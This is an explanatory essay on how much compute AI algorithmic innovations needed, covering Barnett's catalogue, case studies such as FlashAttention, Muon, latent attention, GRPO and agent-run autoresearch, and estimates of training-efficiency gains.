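Nine of the 36 used so little compute that Barnett counts it as negligible. One is SentencePiece, a program that splits text into pieces for a model to read. The other eight compute exactly the same result as earlier methods, but faster or with fewer resources. In ordinary training on many chips, for example, each chip keeps its own copy of the optimizer's data. A method called ZeRO divides the data among the chips, which saves a lot of memory and leaves the trained model unchanged. Its inventors therefore didn't need to train a model to the end to test the method. A few training steps were enough to measure the memory and the speed.

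Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed if a government had capped their compute. The same calculation applies to a lab with a small budget. One of his limits is the training compute of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 used roughly $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and, according to *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), trained for a week on 32 of Google's TPU chips. The other limit is the speed of eight H100s, which cost about $12,000 a month to rent at $2 per chip-hour. About half of the innovations fit under each limit.

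Barnett concludes from this that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. He finds this unwelcome because he worries that better algorithms will make it possible to build dangerous AI with so little compute that governments can't monitor it. He thinks it's probably worth giving up some progress for safety.

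### How much fits into a small budget

An innovation can fit under one limit but not the other. Five of the eight methods that compute the same result with negligible FLOP needed more hardware than eight H100s. ZeRO took the equivalent of about 50, and PTD-P, a way to divide a very large model among chips, took about 480. A university group could have paid for the few minutes of computing but might not have been able to get that many connected chips. Barnett's table gives 14 innovations that fit under both limits, including SentencePiece, for which it lists no hardware.

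The hardware figures are also incomplete. Barnett couldn't find the hardware for 13 of the 36, and 12 of those 13 used more FLOP than GPT-2. Those 12 probably came from teams with large clusters, so the share that used no more than eight H100s is likely smaller than it is among the known cases. This matters less for a team that can wait, since it can run the same experiments on fewer chips for longer. Eight H100s, for example, could do $10^{23}$ FLOP in a year.

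Setting aside the nine negligible cases, 12 of the remaining 27 innovations fit within GPT-2's compute. Universities developed 5 of those 12, but only 1 of the 15 that needed more, which is roughly what we'd expect if limited compute keeps academics out of larger experiments. But companies developed the other 7 innovations that fit within GPT-2's compute. Some of these companies were small, and developers tend to cite their own colleagues, but low compute requirements clearly didn't give everyone an equal chance of developing them.

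### What the counts leave out

Barnett counts only experiments that appear in the paper that introduced a method, so an unknown number of failed attempts are missing. His totals are therefore a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, although the same researchers might have made the discovery with less than he counts.

The failures may not matter much for an old method, since 100 times the published compute would still be feasible, as the Transformer example shows. Under the same assumption, they matter more for recent methods. The median for the catalogue's eight innovations from 2024 is about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and 100 times that is about the size of a leading lab's final training run. The factor of 100 is invented, and the true number could be 3 or 300. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find out.

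The catalogue also usually omits later work to confirm and refine a method. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018), a follow-up study of how best to set up a Transformer for English-to-Czech translation, used about 4 years of GPU time. The four main runs in the original Transformer paper took 64 GPU-days, less than a twentieth as much. The catalogue does include a later check of fill-in-the-middle, which trains a model to complete a gap in a text. The paper that introduced the method used $6.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and DeepSeek later used another $8.6 \times 10^{22}$ to validate it.

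Barnett also doesn't count the compute behind earlier work that an innovation builds on. Sutskever likewise says that the reasoning in o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was arguably "not the most compute-heavy thing in the world," but he leaves out the strong pretrained model that o1 started from. A compute-poor lab can now download such a model, so the experiment needs much less compute than it did for the first lab to try it.

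The catalogue can't include secret methods either. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run the largest experiments and publish few of their results, so the missing innovations may be the ones that took the most compute. Or they may be small tricks that labs keep secret because rivals could copy them quickly. We can't tell from the catalogue which is more common.

The study does not cover post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning. Barnett notes that post-training generally used much less compute than pretraining, so its experiments may have needed less too, but he expected that this might change as labs did more reinforcement learning. By November 2025, Sutskever had seen claims on Twitter that companies were spending more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. If those claims are right, a study of recent post-training methods could well find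 that experiments needed more compute than Barnett found.

### Rising requirements

The biggest problem for Sutskever's side is that most of the cheap innovations are old. Sorting Barnett's entries by date gives the following counts.

| First published | Innovations | Within GPT-2's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2021 | 15 | 13 |
| 2022 and 2023 | 13 | 8 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 used at least $6.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, more than 30 times as much as GPT-2. So although half of the innovations from the whole decade fit under this limit, that share does not represent the end of the decade well.

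Barnett fitted a trend to the innovations that used more than negligible compute. The FLOP per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.14-fold. The computing speed that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must have roughly doubled their spending on each innovation every year.

If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation of this kind will use the equivalent of 1,000 H100s for about a month, a total of $10^{24}$ FLOP. That much compute costs about $2.2 million at the mid-range prices Denain and Wu used. A well-funded startup could pay for a few such projects a year, but most university groups couldn't pay for one. Barnett points out that the largest training runs in 2025 used 10 to 100 times as much compute. The leading labs' budgets have also been growing faster than the cost of an innovation.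 Anthropic's spending on compute has risen about fourfold a year, so it could afford more of these projects each year, while a lab with a flat budget could afford half as many as the year before.

But the trend shows how much compute researchers used, which may have grown faster than how much they needed, since a researcher with 1,000 GPUs has little reason to stop at the smallest convincing experiment. Researchers with more hardware also used more FLOP in their papers, and Barnett thinks the larger supply of chips explains at least part of the growth.

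The choice of models probably also exaggerates the trend. Six of the eight innovations from 2024 came from Meta or DeepSeek and went into the company's own model. Both companies had reason to test their own methods at a large scale before using them in a final training run. If a university group published an idea that needed little compute in the middle of 2024, DeepSeek had only a few months to adopt it for DeepSeek-V3, which came out that December. Some of that year's low-compute ideas may therefore appear only in later models. A catalogue based on models from 2026 would help show whether they do.

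### The reply from scarcity

Barnett's study covers a period in which the leading labs had plenty of compute. He expects that with less, they would run smaller experiments and stop sooner when the first results looked poor. They might also work on different problems, and prefer methods that take little compute to develop and that help models trained with little compute. If so, the compute used to develop a published method is weak evidence of how much a team with less would need to find it.

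This seems plausible, and the savings wouldn't have to be extreme. The median innovation from 2024 would need a sixtyfold reduction to fit within GPT-2's compute, which would be hard to achieve, but with a tenfold reduction, eight H100s could do the work in about six weeks. Many papers repeat their main result at several model sizes, and dropping the largest size can easily save that much. Training compute grows roughly with the square of model size if the amount of text grows in proportion, so a model a third as large takes about a ninth of the compute.

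The saving depends on small runs correctly showing which methods work. A team that is still searching for a method doesn't know which experiments it can skip, because that becomes clear only in hindsight. If it stops early, it may also miss innovations whose benefits depend on scale.

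## Key ideas from teams with little compute

Barnett's totals measure how much compute inventors used, but not what happened to their ideas afterwards. FlashAttention came from a university group, and Muon from a public contest to train a small model quickly. DeepSeek developed two widely copied methods with fewer chips than its American rivals. In 2026, AI agents found improvements by running hundreds of short experiments. The people who had these ideas often weren't the ones who made them work in large models or saved the most money from them.

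### FlashAttention

Attention is the operation with which a Transformer relates each part of a text to the others. For every token (a word or a piece of one), the model computes a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens to get a score for each pair. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax, and takes the weighted average of the values. With queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and leaving out a constant, the output is

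$$O = \text{softmax}(QK^{\top})\,V.$$

A text of $N$ tokens has $N^2$ scores, and moving them to and from main memory takes longer than computing them. An Nvidia A100, the leading GPU of 2022, has 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory, which it can read at 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. Each of its 108 processors has 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory, which is roughly ten times as fast. The standard program writes all the scores to main memory, reads them back to compute the weights, then writes the weights and reads those back too.

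Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoided this by splitting the matrices into blocks small enough for on-chip memory. The difficulty is that softmax divides each weight by a sum over all the scores, and the program sees only one block at a time. It therefore keeps two running numbers for each token: the largest score so far, $m$, and the sum of the exponentials of the scores after subtracting $m$, called $\ell$. Two blocks combine as follows:

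$$m = \max(m_1, m_2), \qquad \ell = e^{m_1-m}\,\ell_1 + e^{m_2-m}\,\ell_2$$

Suppose a token has scores of 1 and 2 in the first block and 4 and 3 in the second. The first block gives $m_1 = 2$ and $\ell_1 = e^{-1} + 1 = 1.368$. The second gives $m_2 = 4$ and the same sum. Combining them gives $\ell = e^{-2} \times 1.368 + 1.368 = 1.553$, which is the same as computing the sum over all four scores at once. The program rescales the partial outputs in the same way, so it never has to store the full table of scores.

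Training uses the attention weights a second time to calculate how to adjust the model's parameters. FlashAttention recomputes them instead of storing them, which adds some arithmetic. In a test with a GPT-2 model, the number of operations rose from 66.6 billion to 75.2 billion, but traffic to main memory fell from 40.3 gigabytes to 4.4, and the time fell from 41.7 milliseconds to 7.3.

The group, based mostly at Stanford, measured speed and memory use on a single A100 and trained its language models on eight. A small GPT-2 took 9.5 days to train with a popular program from Hugging Face, 4.7 days with Nvidia's Megatron-LM, and 2.7 days with FlashAttention. All three versions predicted text equally well. For a medium-sized GPT-2, the times were 21, 11.5 and 6.9 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the six runs would cost about $22,000, more than four fifths of it for the comparison runs with the older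 programs.

These runs were enough because Dao and colleagues had also proved that their method computes the same function as ordinary attention. Other researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it, which changes the model. One such method, Linformer, made training 2.5 times as fast on a set of long-text tasks, but it scored an average of 54.9, against 59.3 for the ordinary Transformer. FlashAttention was 2.4 times as fast and scored 59.8. A lab would only have to check FlashAttention's speed in a large model, while for Linformer it would also have to find out whether the loss of quality gets better or worse.

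The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but real chips round numbers. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) examines training failures that occur when FlashAttention runs with coarsely rounded numbers. A large lab therefore still has to watch for numerical problems, but it doesn't need a scaling study to learn whether the idea is sound.

The main constraint on FlashAttention was skill in programming GPUs, and more chips would have helped little. Dao and colleagues started from code that Nvidia had published, but had to write a new low-level program for each variant of attention, and these programs might not work on a different generation of chips. Their key insight was that the time went into moving data, whereas earlier researchers had been counting FLOP.

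The group published its code, and anyone who trains Transformers could use it. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, reports a usual speedup of two to three times over standard attention and describes a successor, FlashAttention-2, that divides the work better among a chip's processors. If a method cuts everyone's training time by 20%, a lab with ten times as many chips as a university can still do ten times as much training, although the lab saves more money. The main exception is long texts, for which FlashAttention helps most, so companies that want their models to read whole books or code bases gain more than others.

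### Muon

Muon is an optimizer used mainly as an alternative to AdamW, a version of Adam that most labs used for large models. Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed Muon in 2024 through the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The record has since fallen from 45 minutes to about 2.2 minutes, according to varunneal, through improvements to Muon and many other changes. Even a 45-minute attempt cost only about $12.

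A new optimizer often beats AdamW in a paper because its inventors carefully tuned their own method but not AdamW, and this has misled many researchers. The speedrun contest solved this problem by making the current record the method to beat, since other contestants have every reason to tune it well. Switching from AdamW to Muon made training 1.35 times as fast in October 2024, and the next 12 records, set by seven different people, all kept Muon.

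For each matrix of weights, an optimizer computes the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. Muon averages it with recent gradients to get a matrix $M$. Any such matrix is a combination of separate directions, each with a strength:

$$M = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The strengths are the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$. Usually a few directions are much stronger than the rest, so the model learns mainly along those. Muon replaces $M$ with approximately $UV^{\top}$, in which every direction has the same strength, and then changes the weights by a multiple of this matrix.

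Computing $U$ and $V$ exactly would be slow, so Muon uses a shortcut called a Newton–Schulz iteration. It scales $M$ down to get a matrix $X$, and then repeats this step five times:

$$X \leftarrow 3.4445\,X - 4.7750\,(XX^{\top})X + 2.0315\,(XX^{\top})^2X$$

Each step changes every strength $s$ to $3.4445s - 4.7750s^3 + 2.0315s^5$ and leaves the directions unchanged. After five steps, strengths of 0.5 and 0.1 become about 0.77 and 0.71, so a direction that was five times as strong as another is now less than 10% stronger. The steps consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly, and in typical language-model training they add less than 1% to the total FLOP.

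Jordan's group also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which needed 10 hours on eight H100s with Muon and 13.3 hours with AdamW. Nobody yet knew whether Muon would work for much larger models trained on trillions of tokens, or how to spread its calculations over a large cluster. Researchers at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, took up both questions in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025). They found that the gains shrank as they moved to larger models and more text, and traced the problem to weights and layer outputs that kept growing until the chips could no longer represent them precisely.

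The remedy was weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, about five times the compute-optimal amount for that size. With weight decay, Muon learned more slowly at first but ended at a lower loss than either Muon without it or AdamW. A speedrun of a few minutes would probably not have revealed this benefit.

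They also had to correct the size of Muon's changes to the weights, which depends on the shape of the matrix. For a matrix with $A$ rows and $B$ columns, the typical change to a single weight is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\max(A,B)}}.$$

Large matrices therefore learn too slowly, and small ones change too abruptly. Liu and colleagues multiplied each update by $0.2\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$, which makes the typical change the same for every matrix and about as large as AdamW's. They could then reuse the learning rates they had found for AdamW.

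Spreading Muon over a cluster took further work. AdamW can update each weight separately, so the weights can be split across chips, but Muon needs the whole gradient matrix at once. Liu and colleagues wrote a version in which chips collect the pieces of a matrix, compute the full update and keep only their own part. It requires at most 25% more communication than AdamW.

With these changes, they ran a scaling study on five models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's FLOP to reach the same loss. In their fitted curves, AdamW's loss falls slightly faster as compute grows, so Muon's advantage could be smaller in a very large run. They then trained Moonlight, a mixture of experts with 16 billion parameters, using Muon, and a copy using AdamW. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon version scored 37.2 on a programming test and the copy scored 29.3. The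 two were nearly equal on a general knowledge test, at 60.4 and 60.2, and the Muon version did worse on one reasoning test.

Moonshot ran into another problem when it prepared a much larger model, Kimi K2. In a test run with 53 billion parameters, some attention scores rose above 1,000, which can make training break down. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that this happened more often with Muon than with AdamW. Normalizing queries and keys, a known remedy, didn't work with the form of attention Moonshot had taken from DeepSeek, so the team invented QK-Clip. After each training step, QK-Clip checks the largest score in every attention head (one of the many copies of attention that run in parallel in each layer) and shrinks that head's query and key weights if the score is above 100. K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss.

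The table below shows how much larger the experiments became. For Moonshot's models, the FLOP are six times the number of parameters active per token times the number of tokens. Their costs are based on Denain and Wu's mid-range assumptions and exclude failed and preparatory runs.

| Run | Model | FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's group, larger test | 1.5 billion parameters | $1 \times 10^{20}$ | $160 |
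| Moonshot, weight decay test | 800 million parameters | $5 \times 10^{20}$ | $1,100 |
| Moonlight | 2.2 billion active parameters | $8 \times 10^{22}$ | $170,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion active parameters | $3 \times 10^{24}$ | $6.6 million |

Training Kimi K2 took about 26,000 times as much compute as the test by Jordan's group. If Muon's advantage stayed the same at that scale, training with AdamW would have taken another $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, costing about $6 million. Jordan's group could never have saved that much on its own runs, because none of them cost that much.

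Moonshot was also lucky. According to *Dion3* (2026), earlier versions of the software for large training runs happened to store weights in a way that suited Muon, but later versions don't. Most of K2's matrices are also small, although the model has a trillion parameters. For a dense model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, *Dion* (2025) calculates that chips would repeat so much of each other's work that Muon's overhead would be well above the theoretical 0.5%.

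Other labs have adopted Muon anyway. NVIDIA lists Z.ai's GLM-5 among the models trained with Muon and now supports the optimizer in its own software. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon matched or beat AdamW on mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, in runs of up to about $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, although one type of layer still did better with AdamW. Muon is good evidence that a few people with rented chips can invent an important method. But if Moonshot had tried the original version at full size and given up, Muon might have remained a method used only in speedruns.

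### DeepSeek's attention method

The form of attention Moonshot borrowed, *multi-head latent attention*, reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. A model generates one token at a time, and for each one it needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. It caches them to avoid recomputing them. With long texts and many users, this cache can take up more memory than a company can spare.

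Earlier methods shrank the cache by letting several attention heads share the same keys and values. As the review *DeepSeek* (2025) explains, this can make the model less accurate. DeepSeek's method lets every head keep its own keys and values but stores them in compressed form. If $h_t$ is the model's internal description of token $t$, the model computes

$$c_t = W^{D}h_t, \qquad k_t = W^{UK}c_t, \qquad v_t = W^{UV}c_t$$

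and stores only the short vector $c_t$, from which it can recover the keys $k_t$ and values $v_t$. It learns the three matrices during training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model also stores a small extra key that carries the token's position.

In a model with 128 heads, such as DeepSeek-V3, and 128 numbers in each key and value, ordinary attention would store $2 \times 128 \times 128 = 32{,}768$ numbers per token in every layer. Storing a compressed vector of 512 numbers and a positional key of 64 instead takes only 576, about one fifty-seventh as many.

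Anyone can calculate this saving on paper, but finding out whether the compressed model is as good requires training it. Researchers who work only with small models may also have little reason to try the idea. Henry Josephson, writing for Epoch AI, says that researchers introduced multi-query attention, the simplest way of sharing keys and values, in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models that had plenty of memory. Its benefits became clear only as models grew. DeepSeek already had the problem its method solved because it trained large models and served them to the public. A university group might have had the same idea and seen no use for it.

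DeepSeek confirmed that latent attention worked in its own models, including V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Moonshot could then start from V3's design and use its experiments to test changes to it. Moonshot compared models with different numbers of attention heads in runs of $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ to $9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, the largest of which would cost about $2,000. Doubling the number of heads reduced the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%, but raised the FLOP needed to run the model on long texts by 83%. Moonshot therefore gave K2 half as many heads as V3. It still paid for K2's training, but it didn't have to invent latent attention or find out whether it would work in a very large model.

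### GRPO

DeepSeek's other method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), reduces the memory and compute needed for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, receives a reward if its answer is right, and becomes more likely to produce similar answers. The adjustment should be larger when the success is more surprising, since a model learns little from a correct answer to an easy problem. PPO, the usual method before GRPO, needs more memory and compute because it trains an additional network to predict the expected reward.

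*DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with an average. The model answers the same question several times, and the reward $R_i$ of each answer becomes an advantage $A_i$, which shows how much better it did than the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a later variant, DAPO, that leaves such questions out.

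DeepSeek first tested GRPO on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model's score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on a harder set. The model was already fairly good at mathematics. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), DeepSeek had trained it on 120 billion tokens of mathematical text. One pass through that text takes about $5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and would cost about $11,000, which a well-funded university group could have paid.

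GRPO became popular mainly after DeepSeek used it for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. R1 showed convincingly that GRPO could help produce a strong reasoning model, but not how much of the result was due to GRPO. R1 started from V3, which was already a strong model, and nobody trained a second R1 with PPO for comparison. Still, GRPO saves memory at any model size, so small teams benefit from it too. Researchers also used it for SWE-RL, a model that repairs software. SWE-RL solved 41% of the problems in a standard test, the best result among medium-sized models at the time.

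### How compute-poor was DeepSeek?

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. V3's final run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which Josephson compares with the 30.84 million H100 hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A cluster of 2,000 H800s could do V3's final run in about 58 days.

Experiments would add a lot to the compute used for V3's final run. At the companies Denain and Wu studied, final runs made up 9.6% to 22.6% of research compute. If the same was true of DeepSeek, and V3 was its only final run of 2024, it used 12 million to 29 million chip-hours for research, equivalent to 1,400 to 3,300 H800s running all year. The true number of chips was probably higher, since DeepSeek released other models in 2024 and no company keeps every chip busy all the time.

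DeepSeek hasn't published how many chips it has. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was buying Nvidia chips before it founded DeepSeek in 2023, so DeepSeek may have had access to many more than it needed for V3. A tenth of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute would rent about 28,500 H800s for a year at $2 an hour each. DeepSeek would count as compute-poor if it had fewer chips than that, but only as well behind the leaders if it had more.

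Even the low estimate is far more than a university can afford. DeepSeek could confirm its own ideas by training models with hundreds of billions of parameters, which Jordan's group couldn't do. Its success shows that a company can be inventive with less compute than OpenAI has, but is little evidence of how inventive a company with a hundred chips could be. Josephson goes further and argues that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at scale. Latent attention and GRPO also save memory, which suggests that a shortage of chips influenced what DeepSeek's researchers worked on, although companies with plenty of chips want to save memory too.

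### Improvements found by AI agents

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was then an independent researcher, gave an AI agent the job of improving a small language model. In his system, *autoresearch*, the agent works in a loop. It edits a 630-line training program, trains the model for five minutes, and measures how well the model predicts new text. It keeps the change if the result improves, discards it otherwise, and then tries another. As adlrocha points out in *Auto-research*, this comes to about a hundred experiments a night on one GPU.

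Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. If each experiment took five minutes on one chip, the whole search used about 58 chip-hours, or $120 of compute. The agent found these changes on a 12-layer model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), they also worked when combined in a 24-layer model, where they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

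This 11% saving is impressive because Karpathy had already tuned the program by hand. It is also his experiment's only evidence that the gains carry over to larger models, and a 24-layer model that trains in two hours is still tiny. Karpathy expects every leading lab to use such agents, and says they would "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales." Labs already test ideas this way, so the agents don't remove the need for compute in the largest tests.

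Some of the agents' discoveries probably depend on the five-minute limit. The largest gain in a session that adlrocha describes, and in another by a team of agents in *AutoScientists* (2026), came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Halving it allows about twice as many updates in five minutes. In a run that lasts for weeks, updates are less scarce, and large batches make it easier to use thousands of chips at once.

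A longer experiment on image recognition found that some training settings that helped a small model hurt a larger one. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that first tuned a model with 5.8 million parameters and then moved to one with 22 million. In the small model, accuracy rose by 0.68 percentage points when the agent turned off mixup, a technique that blends training images together. In the larger one, it rose by 0.77 points when the agent turned mixup on. The better setting for label smoothing, which makes a model less certain of its answers, reversed in the same way. The agent carried its old settings over to the larger model and checked them only after a person told it to. Model size may not be the main cause, because the number of image categories also rose from 10 to 100, and the study attributes the reversals to that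 increase.

Agents can also use a lot of compute on a small model. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 competed in a version of the contest that produced Muon. The goal in this version is to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. The agents did about 10,000 runs, which took about 14,000 hours on H200s, a slightly newer chip than the H100. At 40% utilization, that is $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, ten times GPT-2's training compute. The best agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

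The agents were good at combining and tuning published ideas. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents couldn't improve on the baseline. They also sometimes rejected a new optimizer without first adjusting the learning rate, a mistake that human researchers make too. More recent models may do better. But even if an agent invents something on one GPU, a very large training budget went into making the agent, so the invention isn't a low-compute discovery in the way that Muon was. Anyone can rent such an agent for a few hours, which helps teams with little compute, but a lab with more chips can run more agents and test more of their ideas.

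### The cases compared

| Method | Compute for the first results | What it took to confirm | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Eight A100s | A proof and runs the size of GPT-2 | Anyone training Transformers, most of all on long texts |
| Muon | Eight H100s | Several changes and runs of up to $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | Moonshot and others with large training runs |
| Latent attention | A large company cluster | Models with hundreds of billions of parameters | Companies serving long texts to many users |
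| GRPO | A model with 7 billion parameters | R1, which DeepSeek built on V3 | Labs of all sizes that train reasoning models |
| Autoresearch | Probably about 58 chip-hours | So far, a model with twice as many layers | Mostly people training small models |

FlashAttention is the only one of these methods that its inventors could fully confirm with a small budget, because it doesn't change what the model computes. The others change what a model learns or how it stores information, so someone had to train larger models to see whether they still helped. The original version of Muon had faults that appeared only in longer or larger runs, and Moonshot had to correct them before the method was useful to it.

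Other labs benefited from each of these ideas, including labs with less compute as well as compute-rich ones. Moonshot, for example, combined an optimizer from a hobby contest with an attention method from a rival company, without paying for either invention.

All five methods are on the list because they worked, so the list can't show how often small teams fail. It would look the same whether 50 teams had tried (a 10% success rate) or 5,000 (0.1%). Some failures are known. Dao and colleagues mention many approximate attention methods that never came into wide use, and researchers have published a long series of optimizers that seemed to beat AdamW and then disappeared. But most failed ideas never reach a paper. The same is true inside compute-rich labs, so their success rate can't be compared with that of small teams.

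Agents make it easier to count failures, because they log every attempt. Karpathy's agent kept about 3% of its changes, and *AutoScientists* kept seven improvements from about 75 experiments. Prime Intellect published the logs of its roughly 10,000 runs, along with the ideas that didn't work. But these success rates are for small adjustments to a small model, and an idea like FlashAttention is probably much rarer.

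## Where the measured efficiency gains came from

Researchers have estimated how much more efficient training became over a decade and tried to divide the total among its causes, because five successful methods can't show which kind of idea accounts for most of the progress. If most of the gain came from methods that help equally at every size, a team with few chips could have found, tested and used them. If most of it came from methods that help more as compute grows, labs with large training runs got more out of the same ideas, and small teams may have overlooked some of them.

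### Estimating the total

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They concluded that between 2014 and 2023, better pretraining methods improved language models as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. (Later papers often give the period as 2012 to 2023, which is the span of the whole dataset.) They collected results for 231 models on standard texts, such as Wikipedia articles, and fitted a scaling curve with the year built into it:

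$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the amount of training text and $Y$ the year of publication. The exponential factors lower the loss a little each year for a fixed model size and amount of training text, and this reduction counts as algorithmic progress. In the preferred version of the fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months).

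The 22,000× figure comes from extending such rates over the whole period, an extrapolation that Ho and colleagues call naive. Their data show no gain as large as 10,000×. They also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text, since both let a model learn more from the same number of words. Even if the figure is right, growth in physical compute contributed more, increasing about a millionfold over the same years.

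Epoch AI's newer estimate of about sixfold a year uses a different measure. Its researchers combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and modeled the score as

$$\text{score} = k \log(\text{training compute}) + b,$$

where $b$ stands for the quality of the methods. They estimated $k$ from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6. The result depends heavily on the choice of family. Llama 2 alone gives fourfold a year and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

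A sixfold gain every year for nine years would multiply efficiency by about ten million, so the two estimates can't describe the same steady process. They cover different years and different abilities, and the newer one includes some post-training progress. Anson Ho, who worked on both, now guesses that the true rate is about tenfold a year, but he is suspicious of what the number means. In an essay for Epoch AI, he points out that this rate would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, though the two designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain.

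Both estimates also leave out differences between labs' methods, which are at the center of the dispute. The 2024 formula assumes that all labs have equally good methods in a given year. Ho calls this assumption clearly false, and the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting it could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates progress shared by all developers from advantages specific to one company. Among the smallest models to reach a given benchmark score, the two contributed about equally to the savings in compute. At the frontier, larger scale alone accounts for more than 100% of the improvement.

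### Adding up the parts

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000× efficiency gain by measuring its parts. The table gives the results of their ablations on a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters.

| Newer component | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|
| Normalizing numbers before each operation in a layer rather than after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW rather than SGD | 1.67× |
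| Rotary position encoding, which marks word order by rotating queries and keys | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization | 1.09× |
| Newer learning rate schedules | less than 1.05× |

These gains are smaller than inventors usually report for their own methods, and they shrink further in combination. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes at once to recreate something like the 2017 Transformer, they measured a difference of 1.33×, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted 3.55×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would do worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The combined gain was also smaller than predicted over the longer step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, at the 7.9× mentioned earlier rather than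 21.7×.

Some improvements were too hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough values from other papers: 2× for mixtures of experts, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9× gives a total of about 76×, and the 2024 estimate is 290 times larger.

### What the scaling runs added

The ablations measured every gain at about $10^{15}$ FLOP, which is tiny. The scaling study by Gundlach and colleagues shows whether the gains grow. For the LSTM and the 2017-style Transformer, the fitted curves are

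$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}, \qquad L_{\text{Transformer}} = 1.9 + 74.9\,C^{-0.089}.$$

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which the study takes as the typical frontier budget of 2023, the Transformer's curve gives a loss of about 2.71. On the LSTM's curve, the same loss takes $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about 1,400 times as much. The study's figure, calculated from unrounded values, is 1,309 times.

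The study splits this gain into two parts. Moving from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for 352×. Developers trained those Transformers on too little text for their size, following a scaling rule that DeepMind later corrected, and the better balance of model size and text accounts for another 3.7×.

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
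| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
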